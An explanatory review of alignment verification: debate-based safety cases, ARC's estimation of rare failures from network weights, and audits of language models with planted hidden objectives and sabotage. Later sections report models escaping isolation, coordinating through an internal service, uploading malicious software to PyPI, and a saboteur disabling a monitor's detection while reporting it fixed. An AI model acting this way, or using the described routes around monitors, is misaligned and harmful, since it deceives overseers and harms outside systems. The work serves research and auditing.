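Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them is the hard problem behind RSA encryption. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides the challenged range into ten smaller ones, and so on. After three rounds, the chance that the remaining range contains the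 factor is only 1 in 1,000.

Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after such arguments arose naturally in experiments. A 2024 protocol avoids it by making debaters write out the full argument in a form that people could check. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

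### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too low or too high. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the prover gains or loses the difference between that number and the estimator's probability.

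In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. To gain on average, the prover would have to know something about where the factor is.

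The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answer to every claim and its argument is robust enough. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power wins on average. The proof constructs this estimator through repeated play against the prover, adjusting the probabilities whenever the prover can exploit a pattern in the estimator's errors. This is similar to the correction loop behind multicalibration.

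"Comparable" allows for a large factor. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so provers have to build their arguments from a few claims at a time.

The robustness condition is called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ*ε of changing. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then errors in a quarter of those positive studies would overturn the conclusion that most studies find it works. Even if errors occur in the most damaging combinations, the conclusion's chance of changing is at most four times the maximum chance that each positive study is wrong, so *ρ* is 4. For a chain of ten steps that all have to be right,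 *ρ* is 10, because an error in any one step breaks the chain.

An estimator can defeat a delicate argument, even a correct one, by expressing a little doubt about every claim. This makes the protocol less useful on questions that depend on such arguments, but it should not reward false answers to them. An early version of the paper defined the stability condition in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

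### From a training method to a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving worked at the time, has tried to turn debate into something an auditor could assess by using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that such documents can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. The institute writes "sketches" of safety cases that a company might one day make, to find out which parts lack evidence. It then looks for specialists, such as complexity theorists, to work on those parts.

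*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks to produce. They then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system advises the developers but cannot run code.

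The sketch relies on what the institute calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process, if given enough resources such as training time, network capacity and good human judgements, will produce a system with some property. Unlike a formal proof about a finished system, it doesn't require anyone to analyse the model's weights. But the company has to show that its actual training came close enough to the ideal for the proof to apply.

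The argument has four key claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. In this setting, a few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Theory supports part of the first claim, since a proof can show that good strategies exist which don't need unrealistic computing power. Developers can also observe whether the debaters have stopped improving. Neither shows that training ended at one of those good strategies. A model might avoid certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from humans. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is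 to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover had not been holding back. They believe exploration hacking is the main danger here, but they have no evidence for this and call it "mostly a hunch".

The second claim has the most theory behind it. Nobody can compare the agent's answers directly with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with an imaginary procedure that examines every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about each line. The prover-estimator theorem is meant to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure if the arguments are stable. Buhl and colleagues leave a blank for evidence that arguments about AI research are stable.

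The procedure could also be wrong. The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, and so does a newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). If the judges share a bias, the agent can learn to give false answers even if the proof is correct. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also point out that a debater could use the same word in different senses in two claims. Judges who see only one of the claims would miss this. An older version of debate with cross-examination penalises such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

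To support the third claim, the company holds debates about the agent's actions while the agent works, and regularly retrains the agent on the results. Buhl and colleagues consider this argument straightforward, although the company would still need evidence that the retraining was frequent enough. The argument fails if a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the retraining would come too late.

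The fourth claim depends on threat modelling and a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and effective sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But the same average is compatible with 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, and a capable system might choose when to make its errors. The sketch relies on retraining during the run, and on resetting the datacentre afterwards, to prevent this.

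An agent that makes no factual errors might still cause harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters can disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Debate has worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without a debate, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

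In both experiments, the debaters could quote the story. Buhl and colleagues note that the benefit had not carried over to settings where the judge had the same or nearly the same information as the debaters. This matters for the research agent because its advantage over a judge would come mainly from skill, and it could not settle most disputes by quoting a hidden text.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had each human participant judge a single debate, so earlier debates could not affect the result. This difference between humans and weaker models is a problem for the safety case, which relies on AI models to simulate human judges. An auditor could not assume that a good result with people would hold for the simulated judges used in training.

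Human judges have weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) added rhetorical strategies to debates with known correct answers to see whether the strategies gave one side an advantage. An auditor could run the same kind of test on a company's own judges, which would directly address one of the sketch's assumptions, at least on questions with known answers.

There is also some evidence that debate improves training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with a standard method that uses an AI model's ratings as the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The paper leaves for future work whether debate also reduces scheming or deception, and whether it helps on "fuzzy" tasks that no program can mark, where people would need it most. Wells and colleagues found that debate training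 with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### What an auditor could ask to see

The sketch helps an auditor ask better questions than whether the model is honest. The auditor could request the proof behind the debate protocol, the results of the frozen-prover test, the judges' error rates on questions with known answers, and records of how often the company retrained the agent. A developer that couldn't answer questions about exploration hacking would not have supported the first claim, however well the model performed on other tests.

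Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average reward, because a prover that often answers wrongly should get a lower one. But the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096. Under the theorem's bounds, the difference in average reward between being right 99% of the time and 95% of the time is then about 0.00001, while the reward from one debate can range from roughly −1 to 1. An auditor might need an enormous number of debates to detect that difference. The estimator would also have to be precise enough for the difference to matter, which raises the theorem's limit on its computation by a factor of around ten billion. Practical systems may do much better than these bounds, but the bounds cannot yet support a certificate.

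Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. For now, the list of claims is more usable than the argument, since it at least lets an auditor see why a safety case should fail. But most of the claims concern how the company trained the model, so an auditor would need more than black-box access to check them. The claims would also be of little help if the company had trained the model some other way. Builders and researchers have to fill the gaps before any auditor can approve a case, and the institute has already based the alignment part of its research agenda on the sketch.

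### Objections from safety engineers

Safety cases are much older than AI safety research. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and engineers now use them for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the practice. All three work at the University of York, which has a long tradition in safety assurance.

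Feakins and colleagues mainly object that work on AI has concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas in established industries a safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. They compare AI with aviation, where confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development as well as from planes not crashing in tests. They also think Hilton and colleagues divide the process too sharply by proposing separate cases for stages such as pretraining.

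Feakins and colleagues also found problems in how some AI safety cases present their arguments. One supported a claim with evidence but did not explain why the evidence was sufficient. They warn that safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases on related grounds and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case should concentrate on collecting evidence, starting with a systematic search for hazards.

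The debate sketch already meets part of this criticism. Its central evidence concerns how developers train the model, it explains how each piece of evidence supports a claim, and it lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the case. It is weaker on hazards, because Buhl and colleagues identify three ways the agent could cause harm (research sabotage, malicious code and escape from the datacentre) but work through only the first. This omission is reasonable in a sketch, but an auditor could not accept it in a real safety case.

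### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

OpenAI wants to use safety cases during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which debate also uses. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

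In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that each review covers the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

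OpenAI says that, with current research, it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage. It relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, a process that does not depend on a theorem about honesty, so its argument is closest to the fourth claim in the debate sketch.

Buhl and colleagues' calculation depends on separate runs being unable to coordinate. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be separate used an internal software service as a message board. A similar channel between runs would invalidate the calculation even if all its assumptions about debate were true.

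In September, another OpenAI agent used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor can measure how quickly that system works, but nobody yet knows how to check for exploration hacking.

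## Estimating rare failures from a model's weights

If a model produces some behaviour only outside testing, an auditor has no examples to study. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of such behaviour by analysing the model's weights, without waiting for an example. ARC's theory starts with a measurement, so it is closer to what an auditor needs than debate or mathematical proofs of safety, which are mainly ways to build a system.

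In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Jacob Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A failure that almost never occurs in testing can become common when circumstances change.

### Three conditions that rarely occur together

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) describes a plan that uses a catastrophe detector, a program that checks whether a model's output is catastrophic. One process searches for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while the company trains the model to make catastrophes less likely. Both steps require estimating the probability of catastrophe, but by the 3/*n* rule, establishing a very low probability through random testing would take impractically many tests.

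Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if an output meets three independent conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million. All three hold for one output in 10^18, so a tester would need about 10^18 samples to see a single case. At a billion samples a second, that would take over 30 years. But a tester who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples in total.

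That would give only a rough estimate, because each condition would turn up about once. A hundred million samples per condition would reduce the typical error in each estimate to about 10%, and that is still far fewer than 10^18 samples. Wrongly assuming independence would cause a much larger error. If the conditions shared a cause that made them occur together once in a trillion samples, the true probability would be a million times higher than the estimate, and a few million samples would almost never reveal this. The tester therefore has to use the model's structure to establish that the conditions are independent.

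ARC wants to write explanations of that structure in a formal language, for a program to read. It doesn't expect people to understand the structure. An explanation could be as long as the network it describes, and just as incomprehensible to a human.

### Estimates that do not extrapolate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about a network's structure rather than from generalising from its behaviour on examples. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Michael Winer, offers the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

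Winer illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, and asks how many have an even number of prime factors. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three and doesn't qualify. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 qualify. Sampling then gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate could start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely, and that knowing the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for any other. The checks then change the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers we looked at, so the overall estimate is about 50.000002%.

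If the starting assumptions are wrong, this estimate could be much worse than sampling. ARC's response is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when something happens that is very unlikely according to a simple estimate, there is a structural reason for it. Someone could then correct the estimate by adding that reason. Christiano's conjecture about networks that never produce an all-negative output is a precise version of this idea for one kind of network.

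In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi describes a stronger form of the principle, in which the explanation is not much longer than the statement it explains. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, finds the principle dubious. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple reason why it would be true.

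The matching sampling principle turns these ideas into a research target. Estimating a network's average output from *N* random samples gives an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the output. Under the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that allows a mechanistic estimator to be at least as accurate in about the time it takes to run the network *N* times. An explanation could meet this requirement by just containing the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

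An estimator could match the accuracy of sampling and still miss every rare failure. If a failure has probability *p*, estimating it from *N* samples gives an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*. Always answering "zero" gives a squared error of *p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. For a one-in-a-million failure and 10,000 samples, it is a hundred times smaller. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, as in the example of the three conditions, and it expects trained networks to be highly structured.

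### How to estimate an output without running the network

ARC's main result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

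The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean, and the second is the variance, or the covariance when it involves two quantities. The third and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. A version that uses only the first two works like this:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
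2. Use the weights to calculate the mean and variance of each unit's total in the next layer, and the covariance of every pair of totals.
3. Treat the totals as if they followed a bell curve, and calculate the means, variances and covariances after ReLU.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The mean at the end is the estimate.

If a unit's total has mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. For two such units whose totals have a correlation of *ρ*, the method approximates the covariance of their outputs as *ρ*/4. When *ρ* is 0.6, this gives 0.15, while the true value is 0.18. But in a random network with 256 units per layer, correlations are typically around 1/16, where the approximation is only about 2% too low.

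The totals do not exactly follow a bell curve, so step 3 introduces errors. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects for them. Wu and colleagues found that if the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *n* units per layer, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/*n*^*K* when *n* is large. For *K* = 3, doubling the width therefore reduces the error eightfold. Increasing *K* requires much more computation, because 256 units have about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues reduced the running time by a factor of about *n* by storing the highest-order cumulants in compressed form.

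A straightforward version of the method fails because a unit's correlation with itself is always 1, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues handle such repeated units separately. When they removed this correction and another, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

### Accuracy compared with sampling

For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about one-thousandth the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their squared error was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling. With eight, the method became worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error grows as (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. Sampling error does not grow with depth, so the method suits very wide networks but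 not deep ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often the final unit's total would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. An auditor who saw no failures in that many random tests could claim only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,900. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, and it outperformed the other methods they tried for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million. For this kind of network, an auditor with white-box access could estimate failure rates that would be impractical to measure by testing alone.

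In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these results, with a prize pool of $100,000. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random network and, within a computing budget, estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling.

The first full phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October. If the conjecture about depth is right, third-order methods should have about 500 times less error on the second phase's networks than on the first's. Good scores in the second phase are therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem of depth.

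*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person team's entry that ranked around tenth in the second phase. The entry used third-order cumulant propagation and about a quarter of the computing budget, and its mean squared error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸. By a rough calculation, sampling with the same amount of computation would have had about 200 times the error. The post also lists 25 ideas that did not work.

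Many of the other methods are unknown. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. The Alignment Research Center offers a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea and, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. An auditor should share this preference, because a program that scores well for unknown reasons may fail on a different kind of network.

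### From random networks to deployed models

A deployed language model differs from these networks in almost every way that matters to the method. Its weights come from training, it has many layers of a more complicated design, and its inputs are human-written text, which follows no known formula. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an earlier study of small language models, Wu and Hilton (2025) tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare word or word fragment. Importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias, worked better than the method closest to ARC's.

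Training is the biggest obstacle because it selects weights for what they do, so assumptions that work for random weights may fail. ARC hopes to separate a trained network into structure that an explanation would describe and a remainder that behaves as if random. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights is trained. But Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

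Winer accepts that ARC will have to learn about the inputs from samples. He reasons that training may have shaped a model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This argument is less reassuring for AI agents, which often read text that other AI systems have written.

Cryptography implies that some behaviours of a program can be impossible to find in a reasonable time by inspecting its finished weights, so ARC wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle is therefore that, for any training method, there is a way to build the explanation alongside the model with a similar amount of compute. Training might then take twice as much compute, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

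An outside auditor who arrives after training would be too late to do this. Matolcsi thinks that if a company were still adapting a base model from 2024, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch. The company could give the auditor an explanation, but ARC does not require its estimators to be able to check explanations. ARC says that checking could multiply the running time by the number of weights, which can be in the trillions. So the explanation would not be a certificate like the proof in proof-carrying code. The auditor would have to trust the company or supervise the program that wrote the explanation.

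### Training a model against the estimate

Once ARC can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it wants to use that estimate in building, by training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. A very rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, so that training may not teach the model to avoid it. Training against an estimate that includes the disaster could do so even if no one has seen it happen.

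Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version of this by training a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide, using an estimate of the difference between them as the quantity to reduce. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the lower efficiency arises because their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it trains.

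The same problem could make an audit misleading. Suppose every model a company might train has a dangerous failure rate, and an estimator detects this in 999 models out of 1,000 but reports almost no risk for the other one. An auditor who examines one model, chosen independently of the estimator, has a 0.1% chance of being misled. If the company generates 10,000 models and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, it will almost certainly pick one the estimator gets wrong. Training a model to lower its estimated risk is a more efficient version of this search.

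In principle, the "train and explain" version covers this case because it is supposed to hold for every training method, including one that lowers the estimate. But ARC has not proved it, and even a proof would guarantee only accuracy comparable to sampling, averaged over the random choices made in training. Multicalibration's correction loop could safely use audit results for training because each correction moved the scores closer to real outcomes, but ARC has no record of real catastrophes to correct its estimates against.

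A regulator could reduce the danger by using a second method that the company had not trained against. The regulator would still need an accurate estimate to certify that the risk is below one in a billion, whereas a builder benefits if the real risk falls whenever the estimate does.

ARC has also considered mechanistic anomaly detection, its term for looking for cases where a model performs well for the wrong reasons. This might catch a model that had learned to fool the estimator, but Winer says he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

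### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi gives the full plan about a 0% chance of working and says ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. ARC has still recommended his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network learns from data and that nothing inside the network explains. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of world history, so an explanation of the network has to assume that pattern. But if the explanation can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi does not see how to decide which patterns an explanation may assume. Looking for deeper explanations everywhere would not work either. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity, and an explanation-finding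 algorithm that worked out the connection could run out of resources before it reached any deception.

Mark Xu, then at ARC, replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since it determines which facts to memorise and which to derive from more general ones without anyone specifying how. He suggested that a good way of scoring explanations might lead to the same choices. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to produce a model that works, whereas ARC's method must also reliably expose scheming, even when doing so doesn't improve the model's performance.

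In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC had changed its position and now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would leave only facts about outside data unexplained, and would prefer those facts to be as simple as possible. It could accept without explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it would look for an explanation of why a model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also no longer thinks ARC needs to decide in advance which facts deserve explanation, because the estimator can use more computation on unstructured details when a question requires it.

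This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but it requires more of the theory. Hilton first defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for approximate arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question of outside data.

Another of the objections Hilton takes most seriously is that a small estimate could be "lost in the noise". Christiano describes a model that behaves well until its input includes the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody can calculate when the model is trained. Those factors have a negligible probability of appearing in any realistic set of test inputs, so the estimated risk would be correct but tiny, and training to reduce it would barely affect the model. An auditor could report the same tiny estimate, but it would stop being correct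 once someone factored the number.

Christiano wants to postpone the question of outside data until ARC can explain trained networks in purely computational settings. He says that if ARC fails there, it won't be able to blame the failure on facts about the world that no explanation could cover.

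## Audits of language models without an agreed definition of alignment

AI companies already audit language models before release, although nobody can yet prove that a model is honest or estimate its rare failures from its weights. Researchers test how well such audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic wrote documents about invented biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained a model to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal that it was doing so.

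Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using methods that included searching the data, examining the model's internal activity and trying unusual prompts. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a later game in which black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

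Marks and colleagues could score their auditing game without defining alignment because they knew which aim they had planted. Privacy auditors use canaries for the same reason, but they also have a theorem for calculating a bound on ε from their correct guesses. No theorem connects an auditor's success at finding planted aims with the chance of finding an aim that nobody planted.

### AI agents as auditors

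People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75), but an auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

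Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. For example, some versions flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. All 56 were also trained not to admit their hidden behaviour.

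The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many document openings that the target model continued as plain text. Outside its usual role as an assistant, the target sometimes revealed things it had learned to hide.

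Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22%. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. For example, when the planted flaw was cheating on coding problems, a tool detected activity related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

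The agent's success rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target models. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The researchers do not know which group is most like future frontier models, so nobody knows which success rate to expect in a real audit. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely during training.

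The scoring was also generous. A regulator would have little use for an auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the experiment could not measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a harmless model.

### Finding saboteurs among harmless models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. They then used Petri, an automated auditor with an open-source version from Anthropic, to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, had two hours to classify the models and got all five right, which would happen one time in 32 if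 he had flipped a coin for each.

Petri's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but this evidence got lost in averages and summaries of thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Bowman recognised sabotage without a formal definition of it. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made its detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed. Treutlein and colleagues say the main limitation of their test is that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors. Even so, one saboteur considered in its written reasoning that an improper request might be a test, and that refusing it might earn the freedom to do real sabotage later.

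*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes much safety research as working on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". It contrasts this with fairness, where regulators have adopted specifications such as the four-fifths rule. The principle works well when a safety monitor has been disabled, but it is less helpful when people disagree about whether a behavior is unsafe or want to measure how much unsafe behavior there is.

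### What benchmarks measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. About half were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear or agreed definition. Two benchmarks for harmlessness could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders without either containing an error.

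Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an agreed definition by testing audits on models with planted flaws. Anthropic built another agent that writes tests for a given behaviour, and checked whether the tests could distinguish models with that behaviour from models without it. The tests succeeded in 88% of runs. A flattery test that passes this check responds to the kind of flattery that researchers planted, but they had to decide what counts as flattery before planting it.

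A poor benchmark does more damage when builders train models to pass it. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train models to score better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures. If a benchmark covers only some kinds of deception, training a model to score better on it might remove only those kinds.

### How Anthropic changed its verdict

Anthropic had to decide what counts as misalignment after its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three cases, and the company later found a fourth. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

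In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet in their reasoning as a simulation. In September, after a more thorough investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

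Several experiments with Mythos 5 contributed to this change:

- Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.
- Researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.
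- When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to PyPI. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software instead.

Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. The biased reasoning also made software that Anthropic uses to monitor its models less effective. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it.

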